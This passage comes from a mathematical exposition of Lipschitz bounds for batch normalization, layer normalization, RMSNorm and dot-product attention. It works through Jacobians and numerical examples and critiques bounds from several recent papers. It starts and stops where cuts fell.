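(γ/√(s² + ε)) · (I − yyᵀ/(n(s² + ε))).

Subtracting the mean multiplies x by I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is the vector of ones. Since the entries of y sum to zero, the product of the two matrices simplifies to

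J = (γ/√(s² + ε)) · (I − 11ᵀ/n − yyᵀ/(n(s² + ε))).

Than derives the equivalent matrix for normalization over the features of one token.

The term 11ᵀ/n removes any change that adds the same number to every example. The term with yyᵀ removes most of any change that only stretches the values away from their mean. All other changes are scaled in magnitude by |γ|/√(s² + ε), so ‖J‖ is at most this factor, with equality in batches of three or more. The off-diagonal entries of J give the effect of one example on another's output.

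The factor is largest when s = 0, meaning every example has the same value in the channel, and the norm is then |γ|/√ε. Channels don't affect one another within the layer, so the constant of the whole layer is exactly the largest |γᵢ|/√ε. For γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, it is about 316. With these values, if half the batch has the value 0 and the other half 0.001, the outputs are about −0.156 and 0.156, so the gap grows from 0.001 to 0.312.

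The triangle inequality gives a looser bound of 2|γ|/√ε by adding at most 1 for the norm of the centering matrix and at most 1 for the norm of the yyᵀ term. This bound is twice as large as necessary because the yyᵀ term only removes part of the change.

The training-time layer has no finite Lipschitz constant without ε, and even with ε the composition rule gives an enormous bound for a deep network. For twenty layers, each with a weight norm of 1 and a normalization factor of 316, the bound is 10⁵⁰. It could be this large only because it is loose, since the output of one normalization layer has variance 1 in every channel and may never come near the next one's worst case.

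### Exponential growth with depth

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the true Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even when only the normalization can increase distances. Their network has linear activations and square orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths. The input is a whole batch, a k × k matrix X with one row per example and one column per channel. Each layer multiplies X by its weight matrix and then divides each column of the result by that column's Euclidean length. This simplified normalization has no mean subtraction, ε, γ or β. The distance between two batches is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all entries.

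By the theorem, for every k ≥ 2 there are positive constants C and a such that, at every depth m, some choice of orthogonal matrices makes the network's Lipschitz constant at least C·e^{am}. A two-channel construction also fits inside any wider network, so the rate a doesn't have to fall as the width grows.

The proof compares two nearly equal batches of different rank (the number of linearly independent columns).

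1. The columns of X₀ have length 1 and are almost parallel, but X₀ still has full rank. Its smallest singular value is a tiny number t. Setting that singular value to zero gives a second batch Y₀ of rank k − 1, at distance t from X₀.
2. Multiplying by an invertible matrix and rescaling columns can't raise the rank. So Y₀ never reaches full rank at any depth.
3. For X₀, Soleymani and colleagues track a determinant that equals 1 when the columns are perpendicular and 0 when the rank is deficient. An earlier theorem shows that a random orthogonal matrix followed by normalization increases this number on average. Some matrix must do at least as well as the average, so they choose such a matrix in every layer. The determinant then grows geometrically until the columns are nearly perpendicular.
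4. At that point the smallest singular value of the first batch is above a fixed positive number. A full-rank matrix is at least its smallest singular value away from every matrix of lower rank, so the two outputs are a fixed distance apart.

If t is exponentially small in m, the batches still separate by layer m, and the ratio of the output distance to the input distance is exponentially large.

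With two channels we can calculate the growth exactly. Let φ be the angle between the two columns. If the columns have mean zero, cos φ is the correlation between the channels. Let every layer rotate the channels by 22.5 degrees and then normalize. Two columns of length 1 with inner product c turn into columns with squared lengths 1 + c/√2 and 1 − c/√2 and inner product c/√2. After normalization the inner product is c/√(2 − c²), which is equivalent to

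tan φ′ = √2 · tan φ.

If a batch has perfectly correlated channels, then φ = 0 and the channels stay perfectly correlated through every layer. If a second batch starts with tan φ = 2^{−m/2}, its angle reaches 45 degrees after m layers. The two batches start at most 2^{−m/2} apart and end at least 0.54 apart, so the Lipschitz constant of the m layers together is at least 0.54 × 2^{m/2}, which is about 550 for 20 layers and 570,000 for 40.

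In the two-channel example, the large constant comes from depth, which answers an objection to the theorem. The objection is that without ε, a single layer already has no finite constant, since a tiny change can reverse the direction of a column close to zero, and normalization then stretches the column to length 1 either way. The theorem restricts the size of the whole batch but doesn't exclude such columns, so taken literally its lower bound is easy to satisfy. In the example, however, the squared length of a column never falls below 0.29 before normalization, so an ε of 10⁻⁵ makes almost no difference, and no layer increases a small gap between these batches by more than a factor of 1.85.

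Soleymani and colleagues extend the proof to normalization with mean subtraction if the batch has more examples than there are channels. They also extend it to ReLU networks by setting every shift β to 2. This makes all the values positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the next layer's mean subtraction removes the shift.

In a simulation of the two-channel case with batch statistics, where a grid search chose each layer's rotation, the constructed pair separated exponentially, as did rotated copies of it. For random pairs of nearby batches, the median and 95th percentile of growth stayed almost flat, so random noise rarely produces the worst case that the theorem describes.

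Adding a linear readout of norm 1 turns the network into a two-class classifier with a fixed margin, and Soleymani and colleagues prove that an exponentially small perturbation changes its decision. An attacker could deliberately look for such a perturbation. But this classifier assigns one label to the entire batch, and the perturbation may alter every example, so the result doesn't directly describe an attack on a single image.

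### What happens after the statistics are frozen

The Lipschitz constant can still grow exponentially with depth in a deployed model with frozen statistics, although the theorem does not cover such a model because it processes each example separately. Suppose the two-channel network recorded its statistics from batches with perfectly correlated channels. Each layer then rotates the channels and divides them by the fixed numbers 1.31 and 0.54. An example with equal values in both channels passes through unchanged, but each layer stretches one other direction by a factor of √2, so the constant is at least 2^{m/2}.

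Real data are seldom so degenerate. If the channels differ slightly in the training data, the recorded variances reflect the growing difference. The layers amplify this difference until the channels are almost uncorrelated, and later layers amplify it little further. The total amplification is roughly 1/φ, where φ is the initial angle in radians. So a frozen network can be very sensitive in directions in which its training data barely varied. Since all its layers are fixed, the usual methods can at least bound this sensitivity.

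### Experiments with noisy images

Soleymani and colleagues also looked for the effect of rank in trained networks. They used small convolutional networks with batch normalization for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a pretrained 56-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. A greyscale image is a matrix of pixels, and ordinary images are close to low rank. In CIFAR-10, the few largest of an image's 32 singular values account for most of its squared Frobenius norm.

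The researchers compared perturbations of equal size. For the 28×28 images, each perturbation had Euclidean length 28σ before they clipped the pixels to the valid range, so σ² = 0.01 corresponds to a length of 2.8. One perturbation changed only the image's singular values and kept its row and column spaces. Another added independent noise to every pixel, which gives the image full rank. A third added the same random vector to every row, and a fourth added the same random vector to every column.

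On all three datasets, the networks tolerated changes to the singular values better than the other kinds of noise. Accuracy, confidence and margins fell later, and fewer predictions changed. Soleymani and colleagues graph these results without listing the accuracies. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they also trained matching networks without batch normalization. The networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate at very low noise and then failed abruptly, while the networks without it generally declined more gradually.

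This comparison is some evidence that batch normalization makes networks more fragile under moderate noise, but the evidence for the rank mechanism is much weaker. The theorem concerns the rank of a batch, with examples as rows and channels as columns, while the experiments use the rank of one image's pixel grid. The row and column offsets are also a problem for the explanation. They often left the image's rank unchanged or even reduced it, yet they destabilised predictions as much as we would expect only from pixel noise if rank were the cause. Noise that changes only the singular values may simply be easier for any classifier to handle, because it keeps the patterns that make up the image.

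Soleymani and colleagues also don't state whether the trained networks used batch or frozen statistics. Pretrained classifiers normally use frozen statistics. If these networks did, the other images in the batch had no influence, and the experiments measured the sensitivity of a deployed model, not of the process in the theorem. If they used batch statistics, the predictions depended on how the images were grouped, and the results may not carry over to deployment.

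### The claim that normalization limits capacity

Than reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that normalization reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially with the number of layers. Than treats the constant as a measure of capacity, meaning how complex a function the network can represent, and argues that reducing it helps the network generalize. Than uses fixed population statistics and the composition rule. Normalization then multiplies the usual product of weight norms by about 1/σ_k per layer, which is small if the variances are large.

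To measure the variances, Than trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The product of the weight norms reached about 10⁵⁰, and the product of the factors 1/σ_k over 20 normalization layers was about 10⁻²⁵. The variances were small at the start of training and grew far above 1 in several layers.

Multiplying the two figures still gives 10²⁵, which is useless as a certificate. The product is also not a proven bound for the network, because Than's theorem covers plain feedforward networks, omits the trained scales γ, and depends on each channel's variance, whereas the measurements appear to give one variance per layer. A channel with low variance can make the layer's constant much larger than an estimate based on that single variance.

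Comparing the bound before and after normalization for the same weights has a deeper problem. Doubling a weight matrix doubles both its norm and the standard deviations of its outputs, so the normalized network still computes the same function, apart from the effect of ε. The factor 1/σ_k therefore partly cancels weight growth that would have mattered only in an unnormalized network. Training without normalization would probably have led to different weights.

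Large variances don't make hidden layers contractions. In a fully connected network with γ = 1 and k channels in every layer, each normalized layer outputs k channels of variance 1, so the total variance is k both before and after the next layer. A map with Lipschitz constant L can multiply total variance by at most L², so L must be at least 1 (again neglecting ε). The same argument applies to any stack of these layers. Normalization can cancel the effect of large weights, but it can't make the Lipschitz constant from one normalized layer to a later one exponentially small.

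The assumptions behind the two results are different:

| | Soleymani and colleagues | Than |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Computed from the current batch | Fixed |
| Input | A whole batch | One example |
| Weights | Orthogonal, chosen by the proof | Any, with their norms included in the bound |
| Variances | Moderate on average, since the weights preserve total size | Large |
| Result | Some inputs separate exponentially | An upper bound for all inputs |

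The theorems about inputs are consistent with each other because the upper bound is also large for the specially chosen weights used in the lower bound. In the two-channel example with frozen statistics, the upper bound is 1.85^m, which exceeds the actual growth of 2^{m/2}. The example can also meet the condition of large variances, since multiplying all its weight matrices by 100 multiplies the variances by 10,000 but leaves the outputs unchanged. The relevant quantity is a channel's standard deviation relative to the norm of the weights that produced it.

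The two papers do conflict over training. Than concludes that normalization makes the loss exponentially smoother as a function of the weights, and so speeds up optimization. This calculation holds the batch variances fixed, but during training they change with the weights. Soleymani and colleagues include that dependence. They fix the input batch, write X₀ and Y₀ into the first layer's weights, and obtain the same exponential separation between two nearly identical sets of weights. So batch normalization doesn't guarantee a smooth loss for every choice of weights. It may still smooth the loss along the path that training usually takes, but neither theorem establishes whether it does.

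## Layer normalization and RMSNorm

Layer normalization computes the mean and variance over the features of a single token, so a token's output doesn't depend on other tokens or the rest of the batch, and the layer works the same way in training and deployment. The original transformer used it, and many recent language models use a simpler version called RMSNorm. A deployed batch normalization layer divides by a recorded number, but layer normalization and RMSNorm divide by a number computed from the current input. If that number is close to zero, the layer greatly magnifies small changes in the input.

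### The layer-norm Jacobian

Let x be a token with D features, and let z = Px be the same token after subtracting its mean, where P = I − 11ᵀ/D. Write

s = √(‖z‖²/D + ε).

The layer computes γ ∘ z/s + β, where γ and β are trained vectors. This is training-mode batch normalization with the features of one token in place of the examples in a batch. The Jacobian therefore has the same form, except that each feature has its own γ:

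J = diag(γ) · (1/s) · (P − zzᵀ/(Ds²)).

With γ = 1, as before, adding the same number to every feature doesn't change the layer's output. The layer multiplies a change along z, which lengthens or shortens the centred token, by ε/s³. This is about 10⁻⁵ for a token with standard deviation 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The layer multiplies any change perpendicular to both of these directions by 1/s.

With three or more features there is always a perpendicular direction, so the spectral norm is exactly 1/s. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the same norm, and Than proves it as an upper bound. As in batch normalization, s is never below √ε, so the Lipschitz constant is at most

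max|γ| / √ε.

For γ = 1, the bound is again about 316 with ε = 10⁻⁵, and 1,000 with ε = 10⁻⁶. The worst inputs are tokens whose features are all nearly equal. When the features are exactly equal, z = 0 and J = diag(γ)P/√ε, so the exact constant is the norm of this matrix. The constant equals the bound if two features share the largest |γ|. Otherwise it is smaller, but at least √(1 − 1/D) times the bound, a difference of less than 0.1% for D = 768. The layer acts on each token separately, so the constant is the same for a whole sequence.

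Group normalization applies the same formula to separate groups of features. Than bounds its Lipschitz constant by the sum of the groups' factors, but the groups share no features, so the largest factor is also a valid bound. With 32 groups and ε = 10⁻⁵, using the largest factor reduces the bound from about 10,000 to 316.

### Two features, and what happens without ε

For the two-feature token (a, −a), the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is |a|. The layer's output is (h, −h), where

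h = a/√(a² + ε), with slope ε/(a² + ε)^{3/2}.

For ε = 10⁻⁵ the values are:

| a | h | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 316 |
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 274 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.999995 | 0.00001 |

Almost all of the change in the output happens while a is below about 0.01. Two features are a special case, because removing the mean leaves only the direction of z. With three features, the token (1, −1, 0) has s = 0.82, and layer normalization multiplies a change in the direction (1, 1, −2) by 1.22.

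If ε = 0, the output jumps from (−1, 1) to (1, −1) as a passes through zero. Two inputs can be as close together as we like and still have outputs 2√2 apart, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The same problem affects every normalization that is exactly scale-invariant, meaning that f(ax) = f(x) for every positive a. If two inputs have different outputs, shrinking both inputs towards zero by the same factor brings them together but leaves their outputs unchanged. So an exactly scale-invariant function has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it is constant.

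ε gives up exact scale invariance, although for ordinary tokens the loss is tiny. *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) proves that multiplying a token by any a ≥ 1 moves the output by at most max|γ|·√D·ε/(2σ²), where σ is the token's standard deviation. For D = 768, σ = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is about 0.00014, while the output has a length of about 27.7.

Papers differ in where they put ε. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (Qi, Wang and Zhang, 2023) gives the constant as √D·max|γ|/√ε, which is √D times the value above, because it adds ε to the sum of the squared features instead of the mean. This is equivalent to using ε/D in the formula here. Both results are correct for their own definitions, but applying one formula to a layer that uses the other definition gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of √D, or 27.7 for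 D = 768.

### RMSNorm

RMSNorm skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the features:

γ ∘ x/r, where r = √(‖x‖²/D + ε).

Its Jacobian has no centring term, and x and r replace z and s:

diag(γ) · (1/r) · (I − xxᵀ/(Dr²)).

At x = 0, RMSNorm's Jacobian is diag(γ)/√ε, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly max|γ|/√ε. Global bounds therefore don't favour either layer normalization or RMSNorm, and Qi and colleagues rate the two as about equally stable.

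RMSNorm has a large factor only near the zero vector, while layer normalization has one near every token whose features are all equal. If every feature equals 5, layer normalization with ε = 10⁻⁵ magnifies some small changes 316 times, but RMSNorm divides them by 5. Centring never makes a vector longer, so s is never larger than r. With γ = 1 and at least three features, layer normalization's local constant is therefore at least as large as RMSNorm's at every input.

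### The bound in the maximum norm

Kim and colleagues bound layer normalization in the maximum norm instead, and obtain

(max|γ| / √ε) · (D² − 2)/D.

This bound grows in proportion to D. For D = 768, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, it is about 243,000. They call the bound loose, and converting the Euclidean bound gives a tighter one. A matrix with D columns has a maximum norm of at most √D times its spectral norm, which gives √D·max|γ|/√ε, or about 8,800 for the same values.

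Most of the slack comes from their estimate of the term with zzᵀ. They conjecture that this term is largest when all features but one are equal, which would bring the bound below 4·max|γ|/√ε for any D. This conjecture is false. The relevant quantity is the largest |zᵢ| times the sum of all |zᵢ|, divided by the variance. For ten features, the conjectured maximum of this quantity is 18, but a token with one feature at 3, three at 1 and six at −1 gives 3 × 12/1.8 = 20.

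The constant grows with D in this norm, roughly as √D. One example is a token with 768 features, one at 0.085 and the rest at ±0.00316, with signs chosen to make the mean zero. Changing every feature slightly in the right direction changes the variance and therefore the large feature's output. The Jacobian's norm at this token is about 1,800, above the conjectured bound of 1,265.

### A proven minimum for the standard deviation

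Few tokens in a trained network have nearly equal features, so a local bound can be much smaller. If the standard deviation σ = ‖z‖/√D never falls below s₀ on some set of inputs, the constant on that set is at most

max|γ| / s₀.

The Jacobian theorem alone doesn't prove this, because the set isn't convex. The tokens (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both have standard deviation 1, but the line between them passes through zero. A direct calculation avoids the problem. For two centred tokens z and w with directions u and v,

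‖z − w‖² = (‖z‖ − ‖w‖)² + ‖z‖‖w‖‖u − v‖².

Dividing each token by its own s leaves u and v unchanged and multiplies the second term by at most 1/s₀². It also multiplies the first term by at most 1/s₀², because ‖z‖/s grows with ‖z‖ at a rate of ε/s³, which is below 1/s. Than states a similar bound but takes the minimum of s over all possible vectors, which is always √ε, so his bound improves on the global constant only if the inputs are restricted.

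A certificate requires a proven lower bound s₀ on the standard deviation, and the smallest value observed in a dataset doesn't prove one. If every token in a million test sentences has a standard deviation of at least 0.5, the data suggest a factor of 2, but an attacker can still look for a perturbation that brings a token's features closer together. If the standard deviation drops to 0.01, the factor becomes 95, and a certificate that used 2 is invalid.

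For a single input, we can prove a minimum. Moving a token by a distance δ changes its standard deviation by at most δ/√D, so

s₀ = σ(x) − δ/√D

is valid for every perturbation up to that size. With D = 768 and σ(x) = 0.5, a change of length 5 leaves at least 0.32 and gives a factor of at most 3.1. Removing all the variance would take a change of length 13.9.

Here δ is the change at the normalization layer's input, which earlier layers may have magnified. If the best bound on δ is 100, the formula gives a negative s₀ and the factor goes back to 316. A loose bound on the early layers can therefore make the bounds on later layers much looser.

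### A bounded output at the price of a large factor

The output of either layer is bounded, however large the input is. In layer normalization, the length of z/s is √D·σ/√(σ² + ε), which is below √D, so every output lies within √D·max|γ| of β. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) defines both layers without ε and notes that their outputs then lie on an ellipsoid determined by the trained parameters. Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set, so attention layers that follow normalization can have finite bounds that they would otherwise lack.

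Because the output is limited, no two outputs are more than 55 apart when D = 768 and γ = 1. The Lipschitz bound, 316 times the distance between the inputs, is weaker than this limit when the inputs are more than 0.18 apart.

A larger ε gives a smaller Lipschitz constant, and the output stays bounded. However, tokens with a small standard deviation stay small, as the table shows for γ = 1.

| ε | Lipschitz bound | Output for σ = 0.01 | Output for σ = 0.1 | Output for σ = 1 |
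|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 316 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The last three columns give the standard deviation of the output. With ε = 1, the layer never increases a distance and its output is still bounded, but it hardly changes the scale of a token with σ = 0.1. So a large Lipschitz constant comes from bringing very small tokens up to the same scale as the others, not from bounding the output.

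### Pre-norm and post-norm

Transformers place normalization in one of two positions around a branch g, which is an attention layer or a small feedforward network. The normalization layer has Lipschitz bound c = max|γ|/√ε.

- Pre-norm computes x + g(LN(x)), and its bound is 1 + c·Lip(g).
- Post-norm computes LN(x + g(x)), and its bound is c·(1 + Lip(g)).

The original transformer used post-norm, but Castin and colleagues note that pre-norm is now more common. For c = 316 the bounds per block are:

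| Branch constant | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 319 |
| 1 | 317 | 632 |

In pre-norm, the skip connection bypasses the normalization, so a small branch constant can offset the factor c. For 24 blocks, branch constants of 1/(24c), or about 1/7,600, would keep the combined bound below e. In post-norm, the skip path also goes through the normalization, so the bound is at least 316 per block even if the branch outputs zero. Pre-norm transformers usually normalize once more after the last block, which multiplies the combined bound by c.

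The position of the normalization also matters in invertible networks. In pre-norm, the normalization is part of the residual branch, so the rest of the branch must have a Lipschitz constant below 1/c to make the branch a contraction. Kim and colleagues point out that in post-norm, the normalization's constant doesn't affect whether the branch is a contraction. But the normalization isn't invertible, because it discards the mean, so they suggest replacing it with an invertible layer.

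Normalization limits the size of the tokens that attention receives in both pre-norm and post-norm networks, except at the first attention layer of a post-norm network, where no earlier layer has normalized the tokens. The post-norm bound in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) therefore requires a separate limit on that layer's input, while the pre-norm bound does not.

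Qi and colleagues connect the placement of normalization to unstable training. An abnormal token can produce a very large gradient, and in post-norm this happens on the main path, so it affects every earlier layer. This explanation seems incomplete, because the gradient from a pre-norm branch also reaches all the earlier layers after joining the skip path. Pre-norm has the advantage that a small branch can keep that contribution small.

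On ordinary tokens, post-norm tends to have the opposite problem. If x and g(x) both have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, their sum has variance 2, so with γ = 1 the normalization divides the skip path by √2. After 24 blocks, the skip path alone scales a change in most directions by 1/4,096. A post-norm network can therefore have a very large Lipschitz bound and still pass very little gradient back to its first layers. *KiteNorm* (2026) analyses the layer-norm Jacobian because of this shrinking and proposes a way to stabilise post-norm transformers.

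Post-norm makes it easier to prove a minimum standard deviation. Let γ = 1 and β = 0, and suppose a block receives a token with standard deviation very close to 1. If the branch's output has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, the triangle inequality leaves at least about 0.5 for the sum. The normalization then has a factor of at most about 2, and its output again has a standard deviation very close to 1, so the same argument applies to the next block. Pre-norm doesn't reset the standard deviation between blocks, so many small branch outputs could together cancel most of a token's variance.

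### Centring without dividing

The large factor comes entirely from the division, since centring alone is a projection with Lipschitz constant 1. Qi and colleagues describe a layer called CenterNorm, used in the LipsFormer architecture, that keeps only the centring:

(D/(D − 1)) · γ ∘ Px + β.

Its Lipschitz constant is at most (D/(D − 1))·max|γ|. Centring slightly reduces each feature's effect on its own output, and the factor D/(D − 1) corrects for this. For D = 768 the factor is 1.0013, so 24 such layers raise a product bound by about 3%.

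Dividing by a fixed number c₀ after centring gives the Lipschitz bound max|γ|/c₀, much as in batch normalization with frozen statistics. ActNorm, the invertible layer that Kim and colleagues suggest, applies a trained scale and shift to each feature, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute scale.

All of these layers are affine, so making a centred token ten times larger makes the output's difference from β ten times larger. The layers can set a typical scale for the features, but they can't correct an unusually large token or guarantee a bounded input for the next attention layer, so that guarantee has to come from the weights. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) omits layer normalization and starts from embeddings with a root mean square of at most 1. It uses the weight norms to calculate how large a token could become at each layer before bounding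 the Lipschitz constant. Without further restrictions, this size limit can grow quickly with depth. If each residual branch can add half of a token's current length, the limit after 24 blocks is about 17,000 times the original length.

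## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Most layers of a transformer process each token separately, but attention replaces each token with a weighted average over the sequence. Kim and colleagues proved that the standard form, dot-product attention, has no global Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, even though an average never leaves the range of the values it combines.

### One attention head, step by step

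An attention head receives n tokens x₁, …, xₙ with D features each. It has three trained matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and computes a new vector for each token i in four steps.

1. It multiplies every token by the three matrices, which gives a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.
2. It compares token i's query with every key. The score for token j is sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in a query.
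3. Softmax turns these scores into the attention weights Pᵢⱼ = e^{sᵢⱼ} / Σₖ e^{sᵢₖ}, which are positive and sum to 1.
4. The output for token i is the weighted average Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Suppose two tokens, 1 and 2, have one feature each, and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The first token has scores 1 and 2, so its weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and its output is 1.73. The second has scores 2 and 4, so its weights are 0.12 and 0.88 and its output is 1.88.

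A transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. It stacks their outputs for each token and multiplies the result by another trained matrix, W_O.

The query and key matrices affect the scores only through their product. With A = W_QᵀW_K/√d, the score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ A xⱼ.

Multiplication by the value matrix is linear, so the head can apply the matrix after averaging the tokens instead of before. Without this matrix, the head computes f(X) = PX, where the rows of X are the tokens and the output for token i is fᵢ(X) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ.

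### A product of two functions of the input

This map multiplies the weights by the tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens too. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) splits the change in a head's output accordingly. Without the value matrix, the difference between two sequences X and Y is

fᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Y) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(X)(xⱼ − yⱼ) + Σⱼ (Pᵢⱼ(X) − Pᵢⱼ(Y)) yⱼ.

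The first sum is an average of the changes in the tokens, so it is no longer than the longest of them. If the weights were constant, this would be the whole change. The second sum multiplies the changes in the weights by the tokens themselves, which can have any length. The paper therefore assumes a limit on the length of the tokens before bounding this part.

The weights cause a further problem because the scores passed to softmax are quadratic in the tokens. Making every token 10 times longer makes every score 100 times larger, so the scores have no global Lipschitz constant either. Softmax does have one, and *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* credits Nair (2025) with a proof that it is 1/2 in every p-norm.

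The product rule therefore gives an infinite bound, but the true constant could still be finite, as it is for Swish. Proving that no finite constant exists requires showing that the Jacobian's norm can be arbitrarily large.

### The Jacobian and its covariance term

Let each token change by a tiny amount dxⱼ, and let dsᵢⱼ be the resulting change in a score. The derivative of softmax is

dPᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ (dsᵢⱼ − Σₖ Pᵢₖ dsᵢₖ),

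so a token gains weight if its score rises by more than the weighted average. Write mᵢ for the weighted mean Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, which is also the output fᵢ. Differentiating the product then gives

dfᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ dxⱼ + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ) dsᵢⱼ.

The score sᵢⱼ changes when token i moves, because its query changes, and when token j moves, because its key changes:

dsᵢⱼ = xⱼᵀAᵀ dxᵢ + xᵢᵀA dxⱼ.

Substituting this gives the full Jacobian in three terms:

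dfᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ dxⱼ + CᵢAᵀ dxᵢ + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ) xᵢᵀA dxⱼ,

where

Cᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − mᵢ)(xⱼ − mᵢ)ᵀ.

Subtracting mᵢ in the last bracket changes nothing, because the weighted deviations xⱼ − mᵢ sum to zero. Castin and colleagues give the same formula with the value matrix in front.

Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the tokens when token j is drawn with probability Pᵢⱼ. If each token has only one feature, Cᵢ is their variance. So an output's sensitivity to its own query depends on the spread of the tokens it attends to.

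### The proof, and an example with three tokens

Kim and colleagues set one token, xᵢ, to zero. Its query is then zero, so all its scores are zero and all its weights are 1/n, wherever the other tokens are. The key term vanishes because it contains xᵢ. The derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ is therefore

CᵢAᵀ + I/n,

and Cᵢ is now the ordinary sample covariance of the tokens. Moving the other tokens apart increases it without limit. A matrix with arbitrarily large entries has an arbitrarily large norm in every p-norm, and the Lipschitz constant is at least the norm of the Jacobian at every input. So no finite constant exists.

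The theorem assumes that W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are all nonzero, which is not quite enough. The product W_QᵀW_K can be zero even if both matrices are nonzero, and the layer then always computes a plain average. Two identical heads can also cancel if W_O subtracts one from the other. The proof holds whenever W_O is invertible and at least one head has nonzero A and W_V. Trained layers are very unlikely to have the exact cancellations that would invalidate the proof.

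For a concrete case, take three tokens with one feature each, (0, r, −r), and set A and W_V to 1. The first token has weights of 1/3, the weighted mean is 0 and the variance is 2r²/3. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

2r²/3 + 1/3.

The table also shows the effect of moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 while the others stay fixed. The output is 0 before the move.

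| r | Derivative at 0 | Output after moving to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |
| 1,000 | 666,667 | 999.95 |

With r = 1,000, changing the first token by 0.01 is enough to move almost all the weight to the token at 1,000. The scores are ±r times the first token, so the output crosses most of its range, from about −r to r, while that token moves by only about 1/r. The slope is therefore of order r².

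Kim and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically on a trained attention layer. They changed the tokens step by step to increase the maximum norm of the Jacobian, and the norm kept growing.

### Repairs that do not work

Excluding zero tokens does not give dot-product attention a global Lipschitz constant. The proof uses a zero token for convenience, but with two or more features, a token at right angles to the others works too. For example, let A be the identity and take the tokens (0, 1), (r, 0) and (−r, 0). The first token's attention weights are 0.58 on itself and 0.21 on each of the others. The derivative of the first feature of its output with respect to the first feature of its input is 0.42r² + 0.58, which is about 43 for r = 10 and grows without bound as r increases.

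Many implementations add a trained constant vector, called a bias, to each query and key. Kim and colleagues show that this generally only moves the problem to a different token. If W_Q has full rank, some token has a query of zero even with the bias included, so its attention weights are again uniform. In the one-feature example with a query bias of 1, that token is −1 instead of 0, and the tokens (−1, 10, −10) give a derivative of 67.2.

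**Small weight matrices.** Suppose we multiply the scores by a small positive number a, and call the new map f_a. Since a·xᵢᵀAxⱼ is the score for two tokens that are each √a times as long,

f_a(X) = f(√a·X)/√a.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f_a at X equals the Jacobian of f at √a·X, so the two maps have the same set of Jacobians at different inputs. With a = 0.01, for example, f_a has the same derivative of 67 at the tokens (0, 100, −100) that f has at (0, 10, −10). Shrinking W_V reduces every derivative in proportion, but the derivatives remain unbounded.

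Dividing the scores by √d is the same repair with a fixed value of a. For d = 64 it divides the scores by 8, and making the tokens √8 (about 2.8) times as long restores the original derivatives. The scaling helps keep the scores moderate for typical tokens, but it can't bound the derivatives over all inputs.

Many language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the zero token comes last, it still attends to all the others and the proof is unchanged. The proof needs only two tokens, since at (0, r) the first output has derivative r²/4 + 1/2.

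Luo and colleagues infer that no global constant exists because the known upper bounds grow with the sequence length and the size of the input. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) makes the same argument in nearly the same words. The conclusion is correct, but an upper bound can grow while the true constant does not. Kim and colleagues give a stronger argument, which uses the Jacobian itself and works at a fixed sequence length.

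Adding a skip connection doesn't give dot-product attention a global Lipschitz constant. It only adds 1 to the derivative of each feature with respect to itself, so the derivatives of the block x + f(x) are unbounded, like those of the attention layer f.

### Bounds that use only the weights

For a plain network, the norms of the weight matrices are enough to compute a valid Lipschitz bound. Some recent preprints apply the same idea to attention. Truong (2026), in *Emergence via Phase Transitions*, lists as background a lemma for heads whose query, key and value matrices have spectral norm at most 1. According to the lemma, such a head has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(D/d), which is 1 when queries and tokens have the same dimension.

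The three-token example satisfies these conditions, with D = d = 1 and all three matrices equal to 1. The lemma gives a constant of 1, but the derivative is 67 at r = 10 and 6,667 at r = 100. The proof starts from the Lipschitz constant of softmax and doesn't account for the size of the tokens in the scores or the values. Truong refers to Kim and colleagues for the full computation, but their first theorem contradicts the lemma.

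Magarshak (2026), in *LAWS*, makes a less obvious error. LAWS is a proposed system that stores cheap approximations of a model's answers and reuses them for new queries within a certain distance. It derives that distance from a Lipschitz constant that, according to Magarshak, is computable from the trained weights alone. The bound for attention is

‖W_V‖ + ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ · maxⱼ‖vⱼ‖ / (2√d).

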